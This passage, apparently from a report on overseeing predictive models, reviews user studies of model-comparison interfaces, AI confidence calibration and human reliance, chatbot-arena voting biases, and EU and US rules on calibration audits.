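The models also need to predict the same outcome, and it should be the outcome that matters. Model LineUpper's example uses LendingClub data, and its models predict whether a loan had one of the company's two highest grades. The best-scoring model therefore best reproduces LendingClub's grading, but a different model might better predict repayment.

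Applying one threshold to both models can make their results differ even if they rank people equally well, for instance when one model's probabilities are all half of the other's. In the comparison of AutoML programs, the best models from AutoGluon and H2O had almost the same average AUROC (0.856 and 0.852), but their average sensitivities were 56% and 74%. The programs' different thresholds probably explain much of that gap.

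The right adjustment depends on how staff will use the model. If they can visit only 200 patients, the interface should compare the 200 highest predictions from each model. For this reason, Wang and colleagues take the same share of cases from each model, such as the top 5%. If the threshold reflects the harms and benefits of acting, the developers should recalibrate both models before applying it.

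The display should also show the uncertainty of the difference between models. In the hospital example, the separate 95% intervals run from 82.8% to 87.2% for A and from 84.4% to 88.6% for B. Overlap between such intervals does not settle whether two models differ, especially when both were tested on the same people. The interval for the difference itself, from 0.5 points in A's favour to 3.5 points in B's, is a direct way to assess this.

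Uncertainty matters even more when there are many candidates, because the one with the highest score has usually also been lucky. If 16 models each had a true accuracy of 85% and made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 87% on average in a test on 1,000 cases. Similar models tend to make the same errors, which reduces this inflation. The hospital can check for it by testing the chosen model on new patients.

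### How the choice of candidates limits the viewer

A viewer can choose only among the models someone else has included in the interface. In a more casual search for competing models on the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings. They found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%, compared with 17% and 44% from their full search. An overseer who saw only those 1,100 models would have greatly underestimated how many predictions depended on the choice of model. When the candidates agree, it may be only because the developers built similar models.

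What users can learn from a comparison depends on the criteria as much as on the candidate models. A plot of accuracy against parity will not show that a model's probabilities are too high. If every candidate predicts the cost of care, users cannot select one that predicts illness. This was the underlying problem with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Adding a criterion may not settle the choice. Marx and colleagues tried to choose among tied models on the COMPAS data by minimising the difference in accuracy between Black defendants and others, but 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best on that criterion.

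When many models perform well, it is also easier to choose one for a bad reason. One lending model may attribute a refusal mainly to income and another, equally accurate, mainly to credit history. A lender could pick the model whose explanation is easier to defend, a practice known as x-hacking. Someone who sees only the chosen model cannot detect this, so overseers need to know how many candidates the developers considered and why they rejected the others.

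## Do comparison interfaces help non-experts choose a model?

Comparison interfaces can help non-experts understand how models differ, but there is very little evidence that they help anyone choose a model that works better. A hospital manager could learn from a display that one model misses fewer patients and another causes fewer unnecessary visits, enjoy using it, and still pick the model that does worse on next year's patients. Understanding, satisfaction and the quality of the choice therefore need separate tests. Five studies that tried comparison displays on people measured different parts of this:

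| Study | People tested | Understanding | Satisfaction | Quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 286 online workers, 6 experts | Quiz | Ratings, trust | Not measured |
| He and colleagues (VMS) | 16 people from medicine | Not scored | Comments | Checked on more patients |
| Narkar and colleagues (Model LineUpper) | 14 data scientists | Not scored | Ratings | Not measured |
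| Panavas and colleagues (SetMLVis) | 8 computer science students | Timed tasks | Workload ratings | Not measured |
| *Are Metrics Enough?* | 4 experts at a drug company | Not scored | Ratings | Not reported |

None of these studies tracked a chosen model once it was in use, and the people who tested Model LineUpper and SetMLVis had technical training. There is even less evidence for earlier tools. Only four of the 16 comparison systems that He and colleagues reviewed had been tested in a formal user study.

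### An interface for choosing a recidivism model

Yu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They used ProPublica's COMPAS records to rebuild a tool that predicts recidivism, meaning a new offence within two years. They had one set of 3,000 defendants, half Black and half white, and another of 1,600, half men and half women. A standard logistic regression was about 72% accurate on each set.

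Their interface has two controls. A slider changes the decision threshold, which trades false positives (people the tool would detain who would not reoffend) against false negatives (people it would release who would). The second control is a curve of Pareto-optimal models, which trade total errors against disparity between two groups. The researchers measured disparity as the difference between the groups in the number of false positives or in the number of false negatives, whichever was larger. At a threshold of 45%, moving along the curve for race cut disparity from 158 to 21 but raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each one-point reduction in disparity.

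Those totals seem inconsistent with an accuracy of 72%. If they cover all 3,000 defendants, the two models misclassified 42% and 55% of them, while tossing a coin would produce about 1,500 errors. A user who chose the fairest model on the curve would then get less accurate predictions of who reoffends than a coin toss would give.

The researchers used error counts because they are easier to explain than rates, but two groups with the same count can have different rates. For example, suppose 900 people in one group and 700 in the other would not reoffend. If the tool produces 200 false positives in each group, it wrongly flags 22% of those people in the first group and 29% in the second.

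A second panel shows the results of whichever model the user selects. In one version, each defendant is a dot in one of four boxes: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The other version gives the same numbers in sentences, and neither shows calibration.

Software in ordinary workplaces may not offer a comparison interface. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on AutoML software for human resources, describes some tools that give users no visual way to compare fairness trade-offs across models and others that require users to program their own charts.

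### What users understood

In August 2019, Yu and colleagues recruited 301 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 15 who failed an attention check. Of the other 286, 93 were randomly assigned to the version with dots, 86 to the text version and 107 to no interface. Everyone answered four multiple-choice questions on basic concepts and two on trade-offs, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

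| | No interface | Dots | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on basic concepts | 63.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% |
| Correct answers on trade-offs | 36.7% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Self-rated understanding of trade-offs | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Both versions clearly improved answers on trade-offs. On basic concepts, only the text version's improvement was statistically significant. The differences between the two versions could be due to chance. There were only two questions on trade-offs, and the best result was an average of 1.3 correct answers instead of 0.7.

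People who had seen no interface got most of the trade-off questions wrong, yet they rated themselves about as well informed as those who had used one. An organisation that only asked its staff whether they understood a display would have missed the interface's benefit, and it could also miss a serious misunderstanding.

The group without an interface had no information about the models when it answered the questions, so the experiment shows only that an interface is better than nothing. A printed table of four models with a paragraph of explanation might have done just as well, and the good results of the text version suggest that the dots were not essential. Participants could apparently consult the interface while they answered, so their scores may partly reflect reading numbers off a screen and do not show what an overseer would remember a week later.

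Panavas and colleagues gave SetMLVis a harder test by comparing it with FiftyOne, an established program for inspecting models that find objects in photographs. Eight graduate students did five tasks with each program and had five minutes for each attempt. They succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts with SetMLVis and 26 of 40 with FiftyOne. In nine cases a student succeeded only with SetMLVis, and in no case only with FiftyOne. Students also reported less mental effort with SetMLVis.

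The gain was largest when students had to find a pattern in one model's false positives. All eight did so with SetMLVis and four did with FiftyOne. The hardest task was to say which two of four models had the most detections in common. Nobody managed it with FiftyOne, and only three did with SetMLVis. Students often searched SetMLVis for objects that only two particular models had found. That leaves out every object that three or four models found, so it greatly understates how much the two models agree.

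The study was small, and the researchers say they originally miscalculated how many students they needed. The students worked with only six photographs, and two of the researchers judged whether the answers were correct. More importantly for an overseer, the tasks were all about finding facts, and a person can find out where two models disagree and still not know which one to use.

### Satisfaction and trust

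Users generally like these tools. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the interface an average of 5.5 out of 7 with dots and 5.6 with text for helping them find a model that represented their values. The 14 data scientists who tried Model LineUpper rated its usability 3.98 out of 5, although its scatterplots confused some of them at first. All 14 looked at the charts of how much each input mattered overall, but only a few used the feature that explains predictions for selected loan applications. Most said that in their own work they often compare models by performance scores alone, because preparing anything more detailed takes too long.

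People may also hide their confusion. *Are Metrics Enough?* reports interviews with seven data scientists and six experts in fields such as drug safety, finance and quality assurance, all at one pharmaceutical company. One expert said that people listening to a data scientist's presentation are often "too embarrassed to say, I don't get what you're talking about". The data scientists relied heavily on performance scores and talked about them far more than the experts did. Some kept definitions on spare slides in case anyone asked, which doesn't help a listener too embarrassed to ask.

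About six months later, four of the six experts watched two presentations, each proposing to replace an existing model with a new one. The first was about predicting cars' fuel economy and compared the models mainly with a table of error measures. The second was about predicting house prices. It added definitions, a description of the data, examples of cases where the new model did worse, and four charts. The experts rated how much each addition helped them interpret the models' performance:

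| Addition | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of errors in different parts of the data | 7.0 |
| Examples of the new model's weaknesses | 6.75 |
| Description of the data | 6.5 |
| Scatterplot of predicted and actual values | 6.5 |
| Definitions of terms | 6.25 |
| Histograms of predicted and actual values | 6.0 |
| Invitation to ask questions | 5.5 |
| Bar chart of the error in every prediction | 2.75 |

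The high rating for the examples of weaknesses is useful to anyone presenting a model, because presenters may be tempted to leave such examples out. The low rating for the bar chart is harder to interpret. The chart looked much the same for both models, and the experts could not tell what to conclude from it. The researchers advise presenters to omit such charts. But the charts may have looked alike because the two models spread their errors in much the same way, which is worth knowing. If presenters keep only charts with an obvious message, their audience may think the models differ more than they do.

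An interface can also change how much people trust algorithms. Yu and colleagues asked about trust before and after the task. Among people who used an interface, 22.3% trusted the predictions more afterwards and 25.1% trusted them less. Trust also changed for 30% of people who answered the questions without an interface, so the interface was responsible for only part of the change. Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from similar figures, as when one trusted the algorithm more because an accuracy of about 70% seemed fairly good and another trusted it less because the error rate seemed large. A third lost trust after seeing that the settings could produce almost any result. The study had no standard for how much trust the models deserved, so it cannot show whether people's trust became more appropriate.

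Preference for a model can also depend on how well someone argues for it. In *Prediction Factory* (Sheni, Schreck and colleagues, 2018), 26 experts made 296 comparisons between reports on models of online grocery shoppers, each time deciding which of two projects should receive $1,000. The reports contained performance scores and a written argument from the data scientist who had built the model. Experts chose reports produced with the most automated software in 57.5% of their comparisons with reports produced with a more basic version. The study measured which projects the experts preferred to fund, but not which models would have been more useful to a shop.

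### Did anyone choose a better model?

Only the study of VMS compared people's choices with the models' performance on a larger set of cases. Its 16 participants came from the medical field. Most were master's or early doctoral students, and few knew much about machine learning. The researchers hid the models' error scores so that participants would have to rely on their medical knowledge.

In one task, participants looked at a patient for whom two models had made similar errors in predicting the length of stay in intensive care. They examined which measurements each model had relied on and said which model they preferred. Twelve chose a neural network, three chose a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), and one chose neither. Most of those who chose the neural network said that it gave weight to the right measurements. He and colleagues then compared the models' average errors,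 where lower is better:

| | 40 patients in the interface | 1,475 patients in a larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5.86 | 8.11 |
| Neural network | 8.02 | 4.10 |

The larger test showed that the participants had chosen the right model. They had not seen the error scores for the 40 patients, which favored the wrong one. In this case, medical knowledge was a better guide than a score from a small sample.

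This study is the best evidence that a comparison interface can lead to a good choice, but it is weak evidence. All 16 people judged the same two models, so the study tested only once whether the more sensible-looking model was also more accurate. More participants would not change that. The neural network used more of the measurements, which may have made it look more sensible for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The study also had no comparison group that chose without VMS.

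In another task, participants ranked all four models for the five heart patients in the earlier VMS example. In a larger test with 126 such patients, two neural networks had the lowest errors and the random forest had the highest, but participants tended to rank a decision tree last. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models' rankings differed significantly. Two participants saw a model's reliance on the same measurement at different hours as a strength, and two others saw it as a weakness. He and colleagues warn that users may look for plausible explanations that support their existing beliefs rather than accurate ones.

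The other studies could not show whether people chose well. Narkar and colleagues asked participants to pick the best of 16 loan models, then to reconsider after hearing what others at an imaginary lender wanted. One executive wanted a model that people could interpret, and a loan officer wanted one whose reasoning matched professional knowledge. Another request was to make fewer loans to people likely to default. To satisfy the loan officer, most participants narrowed the list to a few models and favoured those that gave weight to inputs such as the applicant's credit score. The researchers did not check whether this led to better loan decisions.

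In both presentations in *Are Metrics Enough?*, the new model was better overall, so an expert who always preferred new models would have been right both times. The researchers reported the experts' ratings but not how many chose correctly with each presentation. They also always showed the fuller presentation second and with different data, which makes the two hard to compare.

A stronger test would need many pairs of models, results from later cases, and a statement of how bad each kind of mistake is. In the earlier hospital example, the right choice is model A if missing a patient is three times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and model B if the two mistakes are equally bad. Researchers could give each hospital manager one of these ratios, show half of the managers an interface and the other half a table of scores, and count the correct choices in each group.

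### When people choose different models

Without a stated ratio, people who understand the same display can reasonably disagree. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 21.8% of people with an interface chose the model with the least disparity and 16.8% chose the one with the fewest errors, which are opposite ends of the same curve. Among those who chose a model in between, more leaned towards reducing disparity. Choices on the threshold slider were less divided, with 29.4% of participants choosing the middle setting, which made the fewest errors overall.

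Among the rest, more people chose to reduce false negatives than to reduce false positives. Yu and colleagues explain this as a preference for releasing defendants who might reoffend, but that contradicts their own definition of a false negative, which is a defendant whom the tool would release and who then reoffends. By that definition, reducing false negatives means detaining more people, including some who would not have reoffended, so these participants put preventing new offences ahead of avoiding unnecessary detention. If even the designers of a display can confuse the two errors, the display should describe them in plain words where users choose between them.

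The researchers also interviewed six experts in areas such as criminal law, public policy and statistics. They began recruiting at a conference on fairness in machine learning, so the experts probably already knew about the trade-offs, and all six answered the comprehension questions correctly. The experts thought the interface would make people consider the consequences of each model, but one pointed out that it could not settle the moral questions. Another found it easier to imagine the interface being used to teach the public than being used by policymakers in a meeting.

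One expert expected that stakeholders might say a false positive is three times worse than a false negative. That ratio would set the decision threshold without a slider, since the formula gives 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. But this works only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, which a user of the interface could not check.

Yu and colleagues suggest settling disagreements through group discussion or a voting rule such as the Borda count. Each voter ranks the models, and a model earns one point for every other model ranked below it. If six of ten committee members prefer a model with few errors and four prefer one with little disparity, the model with few errors wins by six points to four.

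Now suppose the developers add a second low-disparity model that everyone considers slightly worse than the first. Six members still rank the model with few errors first, but the other four now rank it last, so that model earns 12 points. The original low-disparity model earns 14 (six second places and four first places) and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two models. Whoever decides which models to include can therefore influence the vote as well as limit the choice.

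### Public votes on chatbots

Members of the public also compare models side by side when they vote on chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site uses these votes to rank the models, and had collected more than 3 million by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The votes measure which answers people prefer, which depends only partly on which answers are correct. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from the site. When only one of two answers to a maths problem was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. They also chose a winner in 79% of cases where the request was just a greeting. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. *What Wins a Vote?*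 (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes from a similar site run by the French government, and found that answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary tended to win. Adjusting for such features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but there was no evidence that the new ranking agreed better with tests of the models' abilities. Good formatting may make an answer more useful, so these votes alone cannot show how much of its effect on voters is bias.

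## Do users notice miscalibration, and does telling them help?

Users seldom notice miscalibration by themselves, and a warning can make them reject good advice along with the bad. They can learn to correct for it if they see the outcome of each prediction straight away, but few jobs provide such immediate feedback. The main evidence comes from two research groups that studied how people respond to the confidence an AI attaches to its answers, and their experiments seem to contradict each other.

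### An AI that misstates its confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Without help, people were right about 65% of the time. The assistant, which was actually a script with preset answers, was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

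In the first experiment, people practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers, then said whether the assistant was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident assistant and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, which was a reasonable assumption because they never saw the right answers.

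In the second experiment, a notice before the practice photographs described the assistant as underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. People had to spend at least ten seconds on the page and tick a box to confirm that they understood it. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they learned how accurate the assistant had been. The share who recognized the miscalibration rose to 74% for the overconfident assistant and 76% for the underconfident one. These figures mostly measure whether people remembered and believed the notice, since it had told them the answer.

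In both experiments, everyone then judged 30 more photographs without any feedback. The researchers measured misuse, which is switching to the assistant's answer when it is wrong, and disuse, which is not switching to it when it is right. They also measured how many percentage points more accurate people's final answers were than their first ones:

| | Confidence 60% | Confidence 70% | Confidence 80% |
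|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no support | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Misuse, with notice and feedback | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Disuse, no support | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Disuse, with notice and feedback | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy gain, no support | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Accuracy gain, with notice and feedback | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The disuse figures are high because they apparently include photographs on which the person had already given the same answer as the assistant and had no reason to switch, so only the differences between groups are informative.

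Without support, overconfidence raised misuse from 28% to 41%, and underconfidence raised disuse from 73% to 83%. Both roughly halved the benefit of having an assistant. The notice and feedback reduced misuse of the overconfident assistant to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. People accepted less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice, so their final accuracy hardly changed.

According to the notice, the underconfident assistant's answers were better than its confidence suggested, which is a reason to accept more of them. But people trusted its predictions less than in the first experiment (4.4 out of 7 instead of 5.0), and they did not clearly use its advice more. They seem to have taken its inaccurate confidence as a sign that the answers were bad too.

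The wording of the overconfidence notice may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, and didn't explain how to adjust the numbers. A notice saying that this assistant is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 80% might have worked better, but the researchers did not test one.

People gained most from the calibrated assistant, with or without the notice. Li and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to correct the assistant's confidence. That is a reason for a hospital with a miscalibrated model to recalibrate it instead of relying on a warning to staff.

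### Learning from fifty answers

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. The study's 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged only whether the AI was right, and they found out immediately. Each person did this 50 times and earned a cent for every correct judgment. The AI was right half the time, and the colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so its confidence was the only useful clue.

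The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions of the AI. In the reversed version, higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right.

| | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People initially accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, while still accepting 92% of its right ones.

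Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that has the same form as logistic recalibration:

logit(perceived chance that the AI is right) = b + w × logit(stated confidence)

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both shift in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. As people in the overconfident group learned to adjust for the AI's miscalibration, their average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9. When the AI's confidence was 50%, they at first expected it to be right about 65% of the time, but by the end only about 13%.

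The reversed version was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the group using it were right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of these people had stopped paying attention to the confidence instead of learning to read the scale backwards.

### Why the results differ

The two tasks differed in almost every respect that affects learning:

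| | City photographs | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|
| What people decided | Which city it was | Whether the AI was right |
| Their accuracy without the AI | About 65% | No better than chance |
| Trials with feedback | None or 10 | 50 |
| Overconfident AI's average excess confidence | 10 points | About 19 points |

Feedback is the most obvious difference, but ten practice photographs were too few for even a statistician to detect the overconfidence. The overconfident assistant got seven of the ten right, and an assistant that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right about one time in three. An auditor would need about 140 answers with known results to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 70% and 80%.

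The dots task gave a much clearer signal. The overconfident AI was wrong on nearly every answer it gave with 60% confidence or less, and right on most answers it gave with 80% or more. A person using the best cutoff would have been right 97% of the time. This AI's confidence had an AUROC above 0.99, higher than the updated Epic sepsis model reached at any audited site. A user learns much less from each outcome when patients rated high-risk often turn out fine and those rated low-risk sometimes don't.

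The decision about the dots was also easier because people had no useful opinion of their own and could concentrate on the AI. Someone who thinks a photograph shows Chicago, and sees the assistant answer New York with 80% confidence, has to weigh two fallible judgments, and knowing that the 80% should be 70% doesn't settle which is right.

Even immediate feedback doesn't always change how reliable people say an AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of trials, the estimate didn't change.

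Some of that stability may be sensible. If a person's estimate of 70% carries as much weight as ten earlier cases, one more success should raise it only to 73%, and one failure should lower it to 64%. Many people would not bother to move a slider by three points. Biswas and colleagues also caution that people could change their minds slightly without changing their estimates. The dots experiment avoided this problem because it measured what people chose.

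### When outcomes come late or never

In the main part of the photograph task, people had to decide without learning the outcomes. Li and colleagues withheld this feedback to make the task closer to most real work. Lenders, for example, wait years for some outcomes and never see others. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that late or missing outcomes would make learning harder.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions and then received advice on five of them from an AI that the researchers had instructed to defend a particular answer. On the first four questions, its advice was always right for half the students and always wrong for the other half. Only some students saw the correct answer after each question. On the fifth, the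 AI argued against the student's correct answer, usually with great confidence.

| | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students relied much more on an AI that had been right. Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The hints are more like a risk score on a screen than the conversations are, because they gave an answer with no argument. They were less persuasive, but students still needed feedback to tell good advice from bad.

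The experiment tested whether advice was right, not whether stated probabilities were calibrated. But the difference between an AI that is always right and one that is always wrong is far larger than the ten-point error in the photograph task. If people miss that difference when they can't see outcomes, they are unlikely to notice a ten-point error.

Researchers have seldom studied feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had given participants feedback on outcomes. None had compared feedback with no feedback. The person and the AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone in studies with feedback, and slightly worse in studies without it, but neither effect was clearly different from zero.

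The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse joint results, perhaps because people could not check whether a persuasively explained answer was correct. Berger and colleagues stress that this is a correlation across studies, which also differed in other ways.

An organisation could give staff quick feedback by training them on past cases. Staff would see each old prediction, judge the case, and then learn what happened. The 50 trials with dots took people about nine minutes, though a patient's record takes longer to read than a confidence score. The cases would have to be typical of those the staff handle, because a set chosen for its dramatic errors would teach them to distrust the predictions too much. Li and Steyvers did not test whether the learning lasts beyond one session or carries over to another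 task, so the organisation would need to check both.

### Changing what the screen shows

Another approach is to present the probability in a form people use better. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to decide whether skin lesions in 15 photographs were cancerous. Each person made an initial decision, saw an AI's answer and decided again, without learning the correct answer. The AI was right in 12 of the 15 cases. One group saw only the AI's answers, a second also saw its original confidence, and a third saw recalibrated confidence. A fourth saw the recalibrated confidence as a frequency, the number of similar cases the AI would get right.

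The group that saw frequencies was more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was higher. In the other groups, switching had no detectable relation to the AI's confidence. Recalibration alone therefore had no visible benefit, although it lowered the AI's average confidence from 88% to 80%, which was its actual accuracy on these cases.

Showing frequencies did not protect people from wrong advice. When the AI gave a wrong answer that contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to it 57% of the time with frequencies and 44% with no confidence shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw frequencies also didn't feel that they understood the AI's confidence any better. With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed moderate effects in either direction.

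It is also unclear how well the recalibration worked, because Cao and colleagues chose the method by its results on 50 test images, where it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06. With so few images, chance could produce errors of that size. The frequency display was also harder to read than necessary. For a confidence of 72%, users saw that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. A simpler version would be "Of 100 lesions with this score, 72 are benign."

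In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave people information about where a model is strong or weak. They asked 272 people to judge from census records whether Californians earned more than $80,000. Everyone did ten practice cases and 40 paid ones, with feedback after each. The model was right in 80% of cases. One group saw how accurate the model was for people similar to the person they were judging. The researchers calculated this accuracy by training a decision tree to find where the model tended to fail.

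| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did clearly better than people without an AI. A single accuracy figure helped little because it doesn't indicate which predictions to doubt.

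The researchers also chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a low confidence or accuracy figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw case-by-case figures were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when the figure was low and more likely to follow them when it was high. Showing a probability therefore makes its calibration more important, since people act on the number even when it is wrong. Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people led to slightly better judgment than showing confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

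General warnings about a model's limits seem to have less effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Before they started, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. Other groups saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, both, or no examples.

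The warning had small and inconsistent effects on people's trust in individual predictions, and no effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. People's trust also didn't become better matched to the AI's performance over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. They take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but part of the effect is built into the measure. If two people both give a trust rating of 70%, and the AI was 70% accurate on one person's cases and 50% accurate on the other's, only the first will look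 well calibrated, although they responded identically. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

### Can lay people read a calibration plot?

No published experiment seems to directly test whether people without statistical training can read a calibration plot. The nearest evidence comes from interviews in *Calibrate* (2022) about an interactive tool. One expert mistook steps in a calibration curve for large changes in the model's calibration, when the steps came from the method used to draw the curve. A smoother version was easier to understand. Another expert thought the tool might suit non-technical colleagues, but the interviews didn't test this.

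Research on other displays gives some reason for doubt. In *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025), 32 participants, mostly doctors, correctly answered half of the questions about two kinds of patient survival graph before any teaching. Self-ratings may also be as poor a guide here as they were for comparison interfaces. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) tested how well members of the public understood definitions of fairness, and found no relationship between their scores and their self-rated expertise in machine learning.

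A similar test for calibration plots would be easy to run. Researchers could show people a curve that lies below the diagonal and ask whether more or fewer than 30 of 100 patients with a 30% prediction will have the event. The right answer is "fewer", but someone who thinks a low curve means low predictions will answer "more". A second plot, based on only 100 patients, would test whether people mistake random bumps for real errors. Another group could read the same results as a sentence, such as "of 100 patients given a 30% risk, about 20 returned". If the sentence led to more correct answers, auditors would have good reason to print it beside the plot.

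## What can overseers demand, and what do they need in order to check it?

As of December 2026, few overseers have a legal right to a calibration audit. The main European and American rules for lenders and hospitals cover accuracy, monitoring and disclosure, but none requires a calibration check. An overseer usually has to get an audit by contract and make sure that someone keeps the necessary records.

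### What the rules require

| Rules | Must anyone check calibration? | Who checks | How often | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Not by name, but developers must declare accuracy | The developer | Throughout the system's life, at no fixed interval | Declared accuracy often is, monitoring results are not |
| US guidance on bank models | No, but it recommends comparing predictions with outcomes | The bank or a firm it hires | The bank decides | No |
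| US rule on health record software (until December 28, 2026) | Not by name, but suppliers must disclose performance | The supplier | The supplier decides | Only the software's users see it |
| TRIPOD+AI reporting standard | Studies should report how they assessed it | The researchers | Once per study | Yes, if the study appears in print |

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. An amendment postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

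Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level and the metrics used to assess it in the instructions for use. Reporting only an AUROC might satisfy this wording. But the technical documentation must also explain why the chosen metrics suit the system, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the developer of a model that outputs probabilities provides no check of their calibration.

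Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Regulators can see the monitoring plan, but the Act does not require developers to publish the results. Developers of most of the high-risk systems it lists assess their own compliance, with no outside examiner. They must enter these systems in an EU database with the instructions for use, which would let anyone read the declared accuracy, but systems for law enforcement go into a section closed to the public.

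Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. An auditor of a lending model may need predictions from three years ago to compare with defaults, and a lender that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have them.

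The current US guidance on bank models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 version on April 17, 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* comes close to describing a calibration audit. It recommends that banks compare the output of their models, including those from outside suppliers, with real outcomes, and consider recalibration if performance differs meaningfully from what they expected. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets each bank decide how often to check its models, whereas the 2011 version called for a review of every model at least once a year. Supervisors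 will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

American hospitals are about to lose the federal requirement that came closest to giving them a right to this information. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, such as who funded it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software. Suppliers choose which performance measures to disclose, so a hospital can receive an AUROC but no calibration result.

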